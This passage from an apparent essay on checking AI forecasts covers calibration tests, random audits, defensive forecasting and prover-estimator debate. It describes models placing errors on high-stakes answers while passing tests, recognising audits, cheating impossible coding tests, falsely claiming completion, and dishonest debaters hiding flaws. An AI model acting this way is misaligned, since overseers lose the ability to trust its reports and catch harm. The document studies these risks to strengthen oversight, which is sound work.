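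Finally, some sets contain no test cases. Suppose a model gives a sensible confidence for every answer in the record, but always gives 0.99 when a question contains a certain phrase, and no test question contains it. The predictions for questions with that phrase could be anything without changing the test results. Reweighting the test cases can extend a pass to a new mix of questions, but it doesn't help here because there are no cases with the phrase to reweight.

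### Adding facts to the record

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy for unrecorded facts. When someone finds a new fact worth recording, the supervisor collects new cases that include it, adds it to the record, and extends the tests so they can use it. The repair procedure then continues from the current predictor instead of starting again. The predictor will probably fail some of the new tests, and each repair brings it closer to the truth.

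Take the 500 legal answers again, all of which the repaired predictor puts at 0.5, although only 10 of the 100 that cite overruled cases are right, compared with 240 of the other 400. Once the supervisor records whether a later court has overruled the cited case, the repair can change the predictions to 0.1 and 0.6. The Brier score over all 1,000 answers then falls by

$$\frac{100\times0.4^2+400\times0.1^2}{1000}=0.02 .$$

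This process can't keep finding large errors forever. The general repair procedure's limit of 1/(3ε²) updates, or about 3,300 for ε = 0.01, applies to the total number of repairs, however many facts the supervisor adds along the way. Adding facts to the record may change the true probability of an outcome, but the limit still holds because each repair lowers the expected Brier score, which depends only on predictions and outcomes.

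The limit applies only to additions that reveal an error. A supervisor might record a thousand useless facts before a useful one, and the procedure doesn't indicate which fact to record next. A pass between two additions doesn't show whether the next one will reveal a large error or none. The most useful addition may sometimes be an expert's opinion, as with the physicians, because the expert doesn't have to explain what it is based on.

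More facts also don't help when the supervisor already has the relevant ones but can't interpret them. In the ten-feature example, the record was complete. But the supervisor could add the result of a calculation, such as whether the number of "yes" features is odd, if someone suggested it. A second model that argues against the first in a debate could make that suggestion.

### Errors by chance and errors by choice

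A theorem that guarantees a predictor is right on all but a small fraction of cases usually doesn't guarantee that the exceptions are scattered at random. For safety, the worst possibility is that a capable model selects where the failures occur.

Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to each of 10,000 answers, and 500 of them are wrong. A lot of money depends on 100 of the 10,000 answers, and the model can identify those 100 before the supervisor can.

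| | Wrong among the 100 | Wrong among the other 9,900 | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall by chance | about 5 | about 495 | about 500 |
| Model places the errors | 100 | 400 | 500 |

In both rows 95% of the answers are right, which matches the model's stated confidence. If the important answers are spread evenly across the groups in the test class, the model can also be calibrated on every group by spreading its other errors evenly. The supervisor has no warning until the money is lost. The supervisor could then add "answers on which a large sum depends" to the test class to test later answers, provided that group can be defined without looking at which answers were wrong.

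The usual guarantee about decisions gives little protection here, because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally harmful. If some mistakes are far more harmful than others, and the supervisor can't tell which, a model that chooses where to be wrong can do much more damage than you would expect from its error rate.

Many models may well have no reason to do this, and the five-step argument doesn't show otherwise. But errors can collect where the supervisor doesn't look even if no model intends it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do safety research, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that the agents are secretly pursuing goals of their own. When developers train a model on human approval, the training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the ones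 that remain are mostly those that reviewers tend to miss.

Suppose a model starts with 1,000 errors, half obvious and half subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. After each review, training removes exactly the errors they caught.

| Review | Errors present | Subtle errors among them | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 450 | 90 |
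| 3 | 410 | 405 | 45 |

By the third review, the number of errors caught has fallen by 91%, but the number present has fallen by only 59%, and almost all of the remaining errors are subtle. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had improved much more than it has. This gap could be smaller in practice, because a model that learns from one correction may stop making similar mistakes that nobody caught. It could be larger if training rewards a model for making its mistakes harder to see.

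Bowkis and colleagues add that a model's mistakes may not resemble human ones, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent writing a test for hidden goals might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't make this mistake.

The paper is mostly an argument and doesn't measure how strongly training concentrates errors, though it cites developers' own figures on related behavior. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but the developers caught these cases, and the paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It focuses on tasks where human judgment is unreliable. The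 pressure it describes should be weaker where the outcome shows whether the work succeeded, as when a program runs or crashes.

### Checking answers at random

A supervisor can get some protection against errors in any set, however complex, by checking answers at random. Suppose the model claims to be certain of its answers, and the supervisor chooses 3,000 of them at random and has an expert examine each one thoroughly. If a fraction r of all the answers are wrong, the chance that the expert finds no errors is

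$$(1-r)^{3000}.$$

If 0.1% of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no wrong answers. So if the expert checks 3,000 and finds them all right, the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of all the answers are wrong. This holds whatever the model's strategy, because the model can't predict which answers the supervisor will pick. It also doesn't require a test class, since the expert counts failures directly.

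The guarantee limits how often the model fails, but not where. In a million answers, a failure rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures, and a model that fails selectively could put them all where they do the most harm. Limiting failures to one in a million would take about 3 million audits with no errors. If the supervisor can recognize important answers in advance, auditing those more heavily needs fewer audits. For example, 3,000 error-free audits from a group of 10,000 important answers would limit the failures in that group to fewer than ten.

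Random audits also work only when a single case can reveal a failure, such as when the model assigns probability 1 to a wrong answer. In the ten-feature example, where the model always states 0.7, about 2,100 of 3,000 audited answers would be right. That matches the model's stated confidence, so the audit would reveal nothing unless the expert noticed the pattern. Random audits therefore supplement the tests mainly when confidence is close to 0 or 1.

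The guarantee also assumes that the model can't distinguish audited cases from ordinary ones. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the audited cases and never fails on those, but fails on 1% of ordinary cases. It then fails on only 0.1% of the audited cases, and 3,000 audits have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. If they find none, the supervisor would conclude that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, when it is actually 1%. In general, if the model recognizes a fraction q of the audits, the supervisor has to divide the bound by 1 − q.

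Recent evidence suggests supervisors shouldn't take this assumption for granted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could all distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use well above chance when asked directly. The study used public transcripts and didn't test whether models act on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open-weight models it examined distinguish evaluation from real use internally. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

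The best protection is to draw the audits from ordinary use after the model has answered. Each audited case is then an ordinary case when the model answers it, so the model has no test to recognize. A separate set of test questions lacks this advantage, however carefully it is written. Even audits drawn this way can give away which cases will be audited, for instance if the model can learn that the supervisor audits only certain customers or stops auditing after the first month.

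Experts' mistakes also weaken the guarantee, just as mistaken labels weaken the tests. If experts overlook 90% of the failures, 3,000 clean audits again support only a 1% bound. A model that can't predict which answers the supervisor will audit may still be able to predict which mistakes an expert will overlook. If all its failures are of a kind that experts never notice, every audit will be clean, and auditing more answers won't help.

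## Forecasters who pass the tests without knowing the truth

A forecaster can pass the tests without knowing anything about what produces the outcomes. This is easiest when forecasts come one at a time and the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Weather forecasters work this way, as does a language model that is told whether each answer was right before it states its confidence in the next. The results for this setting don't assume a fixed population or true probabilities. They hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to make the forecaster fail.

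### Passing by correcting past errors

Suppose the outcomes alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. A forecaster who predicts 0.5 every day is calibrated, because half of the outcomes are 1. A supervisor who looks only at the even days will find the error, because the outcome on those days is always 1.

A forecaster who expects this check can prepare for it without noticing the pattern. The forecaster keeps two running totals of past outcomes minus past forecasts, one for odd days and one for even days. If the total for today's kind of day is positive, the earlier forecasts were too low, so they forecast 1. If it is negative they forecast 0, and if it is zero they forecast 0.5.

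| Forecaster | Forecasts for days 1 to 6 | Overall average | Calibration | Even days | Long-run Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | passes | passes | fails | 0.25 |
| One total for all days | 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | passes | fails | fails | 1 |
| Separate totals for odd and even days | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1 | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The forecaster with a single total ends up repeating the last outcome. Its total stays 0.5 away from zero whatever the outcomes, so after 1,000 days its average forecast is within 0.0005 of the average outcome. Yet on this sequence every forecast after the first is completely wrong. Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives nearly the same rule from the sole aim of getting the average right, and stresses that the derivation requires no assumptions about the future.

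Keeping separate totals for odd and even days no longer gives accurate forecasts if the outcomes repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1. The odd-day outcomes then alternate between 0 and 1, and so do the even-day outcomes. The forecasts are still right on average for each group, but every forecast after the second day is wrong. Checking the days that follow two zeros would reveal the error, because the outcome on those days is always 1. The forecaster could prepare for that check too, so the question is how many checks it can prepare for at once.

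### How far ignorance can go

Dawid proposed calibration in 1982 as a minimum requirement for forecasts. An opponent can make any forecaster who follows a fixed rule fail this requirement. Suppose the opponent sees each forecast and then makes the outcome 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and all the days with forecasts below 0.5 have outcome 1.

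The forecaster can get around this by choosing its forecasts partly at random, provided the opponent has to fix each outcome before seeing the random choice. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that some randomized rule is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run on every sequence, as they recount in *Calibration* (2011), a survey of this literature. Their proof treats forecasting as a game. If the opponent had to announce its strategy first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the probability of a 1 each day and round it to a grid, such as multiples of 0.01. Those forecasts would be nearly true, so over a long run they would be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem, which applies to finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, implies that the forecaster can do just as well without the announcement by using a suitable random strategy.

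In 2003, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result to many subsets of days at once. A checking rule selects each day based only on the past, for example even days or days that follow two zeros. For any countable list of such rules, some forecaster is eventually calibrated on all of them, whatever the outcomes. The list can include every rule that a computer program could apply. Dwork and colleagues regard this as the counterpart of multicalibration for endless sequences of forecasts. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so at any given date the forecaster may still fail some of the rules.

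Sandroni's own theorem of the same year covers any test that meets two conditions. The test must decide after a finite number of days, and it must give a forecaster who states the true probabilities at least, say, a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, some randomized forecaster who knows nothing about the process has at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence. The proof uses the same game, with the test's verdict in place of the calibration error.

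The second condition limits tests severely. A one-day test can fail only forecasters who gave the actual outcome a probability of 5% or less, because a stricter test would fail truthful forecasters too often. Anyone who says 50% therefore passes. Longer tests can be stricter, but each must still rarely fail a truthful forecaster, whatever the true process is. The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test. Choosing a test at random from a known list doesn't get around the theorem, because a random mixture of such tests also meets both conditions.

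The theorem does not apply to some tests that need not decide in finite time and that examine the forecasting algorithm itself, including what it would have predicted on sequences that never occurred. No ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing the best of these tests, although Foster and Vohra warn that exposing one may take an extremely long time. If the test can use only the forecasts actually made, an ignorant forecaster can pass even when the test has unlimited time. Auditors therefore have another reason, at least in principle, to want query access.

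### The defensive method, step by step

The game argument shows that a suitable forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute its forecasts. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer provided one for a broad family of tests in *Defensive forecasting* (2005).

Each test in the family gives a weight to every combination of a case x and a forecast p, and asks whether the weighted errors average to about zero. A test might give weight 1 to legal answers with forecasts near 0.7 and weight 0 to everything else. Let K measure how similar two cases are by multiplying the weights that each test gives them and adding up the products, so cases are similar if the same tests pick them out. Before forecast t, the method considers the sum

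$$S_t(p)=\sum_{s<t}K\big((x_t,p),(x_s,p_s)\big)\,(y_s-p_s),$$

which adds up past errors and counts those on similar cases more heavily. It then takes these steps:

1. If S_t(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if S_t(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, the sum is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a forecast in between at which it is zero, by repeatedly halving the interval.

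Suppose two past cases have the same recorded facts as today's. One had a forecast of 0.2 and an outcome of 1, an error of +0.8. The other had a forecast of 0.8 and an outcome of 0, an error of −0.8. Let the similarity between two forecasts be 1 minus their absolute difference, and let S(p) be the sum of the past errors, each weighted by its forecast's similarity to p. Then S(0) = 0.48, S(1) = −0.48 and S(0.5) = 0. The record suggests that forecasts near 0.2 are too low and forecasts near 0.8 are too high, and the two corrections cancel at 0.5.

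To see why this works, let R_t be the list of accumulated weighted errors after t rounds, with one entry for each test, and let w_t be the list of weights on round t. Squaring the length of R_t gives

$$\|R_t\|^2=\|R_{t-1}\|^2+2\,(y_t-p_t)\,S_t(p_t)+(y_t-p_t)^2\,\|w_t\|^2 .$$

The middle term is never positive. It is zero if the sum is zero. If the forecast is 1, the error can't be positive and the sum isn't negative, and if the forecast is 0, both signs are reversed. Suppose the squared weights on any round add up to at most 1. The last term is then at most 1, so after T rounds the squared length is at most T. No test's accumulated error can exceed √T, and its average error is at most

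$$\frac{\sqrt T}{T}=\frac1{\sqrt T},$$

which is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds. The argument never mentions where the outcomes come from.

The same bound applies to any distinguisher that takes the case, the forecast and the outcome as input, if its output on outcome 1 minus its output on outcome 0 is one of the weights. Perdomo and Recht therefore call the forecasts outcome indistinguishable over the sequence.

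The method needs no randomness, even against an opponent who sees each forecast, because the weights change continuously with the forecast. Against the opponent described earlier, with tests for each range of forecasts, most forecasts settle close to 0.5, some just above and some just below. A test with a sharp boundary at 0.5 would separate these two groups and show large errors in each, but a test whose weight changes gradually averages their errors together.

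The bound gets worse when many tests apply to the same case. If a case can belong to k groups at once, the squared weights can add up to k, so the bound becomes √(k/T). With a million overlapping groups, reaching an error of 0.01 could take 10 billion rounds. In *Online Multivalid Learning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) achieve multicalibration against an opponent with an error of about √(log k/T), which would take about 140,000 rounds, ignoring constants. They track a quantity dominated by the worst current errors instead of the sum of all squared errors, and they return to randomized forecasts. Each round can still be slow, because its computation is proportional to the number of groups that contain the current case.

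### Forecasting more than yes or no

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to outcomes that can be one of many categories, a number or a list of numbers. The forecaster states a whole distribution, and its average error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The method covers some infinite classes of tests without going through the tests one by one, which earlier methods could do efficiently only for yes-or-no outcomes.

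In one example, a forecaster predicts rainfall in all 50 US states each day. The tests compare the average rainfall in each state with the forecast average and check whether pairs of states are wet together as often as the forecasts imply. The forecaster can pass with a distribution that contains only 51 possible rainfall maps. That distribution is not a full account of the weather, but tests of averages and pairs can't reveal how few maps it contains.

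The same approach applies to predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Farina and Perdomo consider tests that are linear in some fixed numerical summary of the preceding text. When that summary and the tests are scaled to size 1, the average error after T predictions is at most 4/√T, or 0.01 after 160,000 predictions. They state that the method doesn't guarantee predictions close to a true distribution, and that a true distribution may not exist in this setting.

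These rates depend on the error measure. If the supervisor instead adds up the absolute calibration error over every distinct forecast, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance.

### Tests and distinguishers

A forecaster tries to maximize its chance of passing a test, whereas a distinguisher's output is neither good nor bad. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that estimates the fraction of 1s in each of two groups and outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the two estimates.

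In the set of 1,000 medical and legal answers, 90% of the medical answers and 50% of the legal ones are right. The gap on real outcomes is therefore 0.4, and the procedure outputs 1 about 60% of the time. The original model assigned 0.7 to both topics, so its modelled outcomes have almost no gap and the output is nearly always 1. If an output of 1 counts as a pass, the original model's outcomes pass more often than the real ones. As a distinguisher, the procedure has an advantage of about 0.4 against the original model and almost none against the repaired one, which assigns 0.9 to medical answers and 0.5 to legal ones.

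A distinguisher can also detect outcomes that match the forecasts too closely. If outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 for 10,000 days and the forecast is always 0.5, the total error is zero. With fair coin tosses, the total error would typically be about 50, and it would be at most 4 only about 7% of the time. A distinguisher that reads the whole record and outputs 1 when the total error is at most 4 therefore has an advantage of about 0.93, even though a test that rewards small errors would give these forecasts a perfect score.

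Vovk (2018), in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution*, shows that the defensive method produces suspiciously good records of this kind in general. Its forecasts can be expected to look better calibrated than the true probabilities would. He has little doubt that the true probabilities are more useful, but finds it unclear in what way they are better. In simple cases, they are better because they are more accurate. On fair coin tosses, a forecaster who repeats the last outcome keeps the total error at 0.5 but has a Brier score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for one who always says 0.5.

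Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that any truthful forecaster would probably pass. It gives no useful guarantee for the procedure with two groups, because under some truths that procedure would almost never output 1. As Dwork and colleagues describe it, Sandroni's forecaster has to do only as well as whichever hypothetical truth does worst on the test, while a predictor that satisfies OI has to match the actual outcomes. Passing against distinguishers is therefore more informative about the outcomes.

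Passing an OI test with access to predictions doesn't necessarily reveal more about the forecaster's knowledge, though. This form of OI is equivalent to multicalibration, so a supervisor can check calibration on each topic instead of comparing medicine and law. True probabilities pass those checks, but a defensive forecaster who gets feedback after every answer can pass them too.

### Tests that are too hard to pass in ignorance

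One reply to Sandroni is that his forecaster may need an impossible amount of computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) constructs a simple test that could require this much computation to pass. The test treats the sequence of outcomes as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors, such as 15 followed by 5 and 3. If the factors are wrong, the forecaster passes. If they are right, it passes only if it assigned them a probability of at least ε, given the number.

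A truthful forecaster rarely fails, because failure requires an event to which it correctly gave a probability below ε. An ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, including one that gives the right factors of a number nobody has factored. It must therefore give those factors a probability of at least ε before seeing them. Anyone could then factor the number by drawing continuations from its forecasts. With ε = 0.01, about 300 draws would include the right factors with 95% probability. Checking each draw takes only multiplication and a test for primes. Much of modern cryptography relies on the belief that no efficient method can factor large numbers.

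Fortnow and Vohra also show that, for any limit on a forecaster's computing time, there is a somewhat slower test that no ignorant forecaster within the limit can always pass. For a single forecaster with a fixed rule, the test runs the forecaster's program and builds a sequence of outcomes, choosing each day an outcome the program considers at most 50% likely. Over 20 days, the program gives the whole sequence a probability of at most about one in a million. The test fails a forecaster if this exact sequence occurs and the forecaster gave it too low a probability, which hardly ever happens to truthful forecasters.

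Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting algorithms. That seems too broad for calibration tests. The defensive method passes tests based on weighted averages of errors with little computation, the amount per forecast being roughly proportional to the number of tests, and Fortnow and Vohra's result doesn't make those tests any harder. Their result does show that a supervisor can sometimes choose a test that requires real ability to pass. Even then, passing the factoring test would demonstrate an ability to factor numbers, not knowledge of the process that generated the outcomes.

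Foster and Vohra also conclude that passing a simple test is little reason to trust a forecaster vastly more complicated than the test. This is worrying for a weaker supervisor, whose tests are always much simpler than the forecaster being tested.

### Comparing rival forecasters

Scores such as the Brier score can rank forecasters but can't certify a single forecaster. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25, which is the best possible score for fair coin tosses but a poor one for alternating outcomes, so a supervisor who doesn't know which process is at work can't tell whether the score is good. If the outcomes alternate, a rival who forecasts 0.1 before each 0 and 0.9 before each 1 can reveal the problem by scoring 0.01. Foster and Vohra use this rival to show the weakness of calibration, since it fails the calibration check that the constant forecast of 0.5 passes.

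If one of two forecasters states the true probabilities, comparing their forecasts can identify that forecaster. Suppose the informed forecaster gives each actual outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. After ten days, the informed forecaster's probability for the whole record is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times the other's. Feinberg and Stewart proposed another test in 2008, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the other made a particular forecast. A forecaster who always says 0.5 fails this test if the other correctly alternates between 0 and 1.

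The reliability of these methods depends on the rival forecaster. If a forecaster knows the rival's algorithm and the method of comparison, the comparison becomes a known test, and Sandroni's theorem applies again. If neither forecaster is informed, both can pass with false forecasts, whatever the outcomes. A comparison can therefore show that one model predicts better than another without showing that either model's forecasts are close to the true probabilities.

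### What a pass shows about knowledge

If an informed forecaster and an ignorant one each have a 95% chance of passing a test, a pass gives no reason to favor one over the other. A supervisor faces this problem when the forecaster knows the tests, sees every outcome and has enough computing power to prepare. A pass does show that the stated probabilities matched the outcomes on those tests, which is useful for judging past decisions, but not that the forecaster could have said anything useful about the next case without the feedback.

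Correction from feedback matters for language models because a developer can add it to a finished model. Gupta and colleagues point out that their methods can supply uncertainty estimates for any predictor, however it was trained. If a program adjusts a model's confidence after each graded answer, a good calibration record may reflect those adjustments rather than the model's ability to detect its own errors.

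A supervisor can remove this possibility by freezing the model and its confidence scores before drawing fresh cases, and withholding the grades until all the forecasts have been made. A pass is then evidence that the predictor already contained information about average outcomes in the tested groups. That may be very little information, since a predictor that always outputs 0.5 passes when the outcomes are fair coin tosses.

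If the sequence continues, the supervisor can ask the forecaster for commitments about the future. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein in which the forecaster names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict later frequencies sharply. An informed forecaster passes this test and an uninformed one can't, but the supervisor has to know beforehand that the process's long-run behavior can be learned from data.

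## Debate between models as a way to strengthen the supervisor

A supervisor who lacks a test may be able to get one from another model. In the example with ten yes-or-no features, a second model as capable as the first might have suggested counting the "yes" features. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei built on this idea with a procedure called debate, in which two models argue about a claim and a person decides which is right.

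*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates debate with a long computer program. One model writes the program, and the other claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that calls a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed, which the judge can check without reading the program.

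*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation with s logical operations, a judge can decide a debate by reading at most log(s) + 3 bits of it, or about 23 bits for a million operations. But the original theory of debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument, which real models can't always do.

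### A flaw that neither debater can find

Suppose a number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because nothing between 2 and its square root divides it. The debater splits this range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor.

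Exactly one of the ten claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. An honest opponent who picks an interval at random has about a one in ten chance of being right. The dishonest debater then splits that interval into ten more, and this continues for about 300 rounds, until one number is left for the judge to test. The opponent has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of picking correctly every time, so the judge will almost certainly find that the number is not a divisor. The false claim then wins, even though both debaters knew it was false.

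This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported in 2020 that it had come up in debates between people. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. (In the example, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test too. The problem matters more when the debaters' reasons for suspecting a flaw are ones the judge can't follow.)

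An earlier protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the program, that would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version of an argument can be too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short. Debates therefore split claims into parts and follow only one part at a time.

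### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

The newer protocol gives the two models different roles. The prover makes a claim and splits it into parts. The estimator only provides probabilities and never has to locate the flaw.

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability p that it is. A random draw produces "true" with probability p, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
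2. The prover says whether p is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims whose answers together settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers to the q subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, which implies that the claim is true (1) or false (0). If the prover said p was too low, it earns this value minus p. If it said too high, it earns p minus this value. If it said about right, it earns nothing.
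5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement replaces the random draw. The prover has to supply the evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to what came before.

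The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The rewards grow by a constant factor each round, so the human judgement at the end counts the most.

### One broken function among ten

Suppose a program works only if all ten of its functions are correct. Both models can tell that exactly one function is broken, but neither can tell which. The prover claims that the program works.

The estimator gives the program a 0 probability of working, and gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten combinations in which one function is broken and the other nine are correct. Every draw therefore implies that the program doesn't work, which agrees with the 0. Each function has a 0.9 probability of being correct. The estimator has to give probabilities to combinations because, if it had treated the functions as independent, all ten would have been correct in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of draws, and the prover could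 have profited by saying that 0 was too low.

Now the prover picks a function and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the function is correct and the prover earns 0.1, and one time in ten it is broken and the prover loses 0.9. On average it earns

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0 .$$

Answering "too high" also earns the prover 0 on average. If the prover instead splits the function into ten parts for another round, the estimator gives each part a probability of 0.99, and the prover's average reward is again 0. The prover doesn't earn the opening reward either, because it answered "true" and the draw is always "false". An honest prover would have answered that the program is broken and earned the opening reward every time.

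The estimator needs about as much information as the prover has. Suppose the prover can tell that five of the functions are not the broken one. If the estimator still gives each function 0.9, the prover can choose one of those five, answer "too low" and score 0.1 every time. An estimator that can also rule them out would give them 1 and the other five 0.8, and the prover's average score would return to 0.

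This is outcome indistinguishability with the prover as the distinguisher. The estimator can be wrong about individual subclaims as long as the prover can't tell its probabilities from the truth well enough to gain an advantage. The proof that such an estimator exists adapts the repair procedure described earlier. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and shifts them whenever some strategy available to the prover has an advantage of δ or more.

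With q subclaims there are 2^q combinations, and the procedure makes at most about 2^q/δ² shifts, each of which changes 2^q probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow another factor of 2^q for stating the full set of probabilities and a factor of q for consulting the prover about each subclaim. The estimator's size in each round is then of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}}{\delta^2}.$$

Ignoring constants and the length of the input, the size is about 614,000 for q = 3 and δ = 0.05. It rises to about 65.5 million for q = 5, and to more than 4 trillion for the ten functions above. So the method suits arguments that split each claim into only a few parts.

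### Completeness, soundness and stability

The main theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can secure a stated minimum reward, however capable the estimator is. Soundness means that against any prover, some estimator of the size just described can keep the prover's average reward close to that minimum times the fraction of claims the prover answers correctly. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than an honest one.

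Completeness requires that the prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and that the argument is stable, meaning small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. If 40 of 60 studies favor the drug, the majority disappears when 10 of those 40 turn out to be flawed. If the 10 are chosen at random, each favorable study is overturned with probability 1/4, while the majority is lost with probability 1, so ρ is 4. The program with ten functions is more fragile. If all ten functions are correct, a single error changes the answer, and each function has a 1/10 chance of being the one that is wrong,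 so ρ is 10. In general, when a claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are true, ρ equals q.

The rewards grow by a factor of ρ per round so that a dishonest estimator loses. Suppose ρ is 2, the debate splits the claim once, and the reward scales are 1/4 for the opening, 1/2 for the next round and 1 for the human judgement. The claim is true and the prover says so, but the estimator gives it a probability of only 0.6. This saves the estimator 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1 on the opening reward. If it then gives correct probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true, and the prover earns 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2 for having said "too low". To avoid that, the estimator has to make its probabilities for the subclaims consistent with 0.6, which by stability requires an error of at least 0.2 on one of them. The prover picks that subclaim, and the estimator loses 0.2 when the person judges it.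 In both cases the estimator loses more than the 0.1 it saved.

The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the first version's main theorem. According to the protocol's announcement, the first version required arguments to withstand errors up to some fixed size ε and made the rewards grow by a factor of at least 1/ε. The revised condition limits the effect of every error in proportion to its size, and the rewards grow at the matching rate ρ. The corrected proof uses this to show that an estimator can never gain more by lying in one round than it loses in a later one.

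Stability also determines how much training the method needs. The honest prover's minimum reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. In ordinary recursive debate, an opponent who guesses where the flaw is would succeed about once in q^d debates, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims and six levels, that is once in a million debates. With ρ = 2 and the same six levels, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 2⁶, or 64, debates to give a useful signal.

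The estimator's errors have to be small compared with that minimum reward, so δ = 0.05 is too loose in practice. With q = 3, ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover earns only 1/16. For the theorem to guarantee that the prover is right in 95% of cases, δ must be about 0.00009, which raises the estimator's size from 614,000 to about 190 billion.

The theorem also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. The procedure in the proof requires the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* says this is probably unavoidable. Developers would have to hope that training finds a good enough estimator.

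### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who had worked on the original problem, commented on the protocol when Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced it in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

Her main point was that it is hard to get the estimator to reject obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and delicate. Rejecting obfuscated arguments alone isn't hard, she said, because a judge can always ignore any argument that might be obfuscated. She also said that the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post.

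The primality example supports her. Suppose the number is prime and an honest prover argues this by splitting the range into ten intervals. Every interval has to be free of divisors, so ρ is 10. After 300 levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is too small to be useful for training. The theorem still limits what a liar can earn, but it gives an honest prover almost no reason to make this argument. A mathematical proof in which every step is necessary has the same weakness.

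Geoffrey Irving agreed with her and said that his team hoped to run more debates with people and to build datasets that probe for obfuscated arguments. His colleague Jacob Pfau said the new result should be a significant update for most people who knew of the problem, and asked whether she had already taken the problem to be only about honest arguments. Pfau agreed that finding out how often stable arguments exist was a priority. He suggested, among other things, having models debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the proof.

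Prover-estimator debate can make some fragile arguments stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. But the protocol doesn't check that the pieces are independent. If ten studies all use the same faulty dataset, they may look like ten pieces of evidence when they are only one. A false claim can then benefit from the vote too, so independence matters for safety as well as usefulness.

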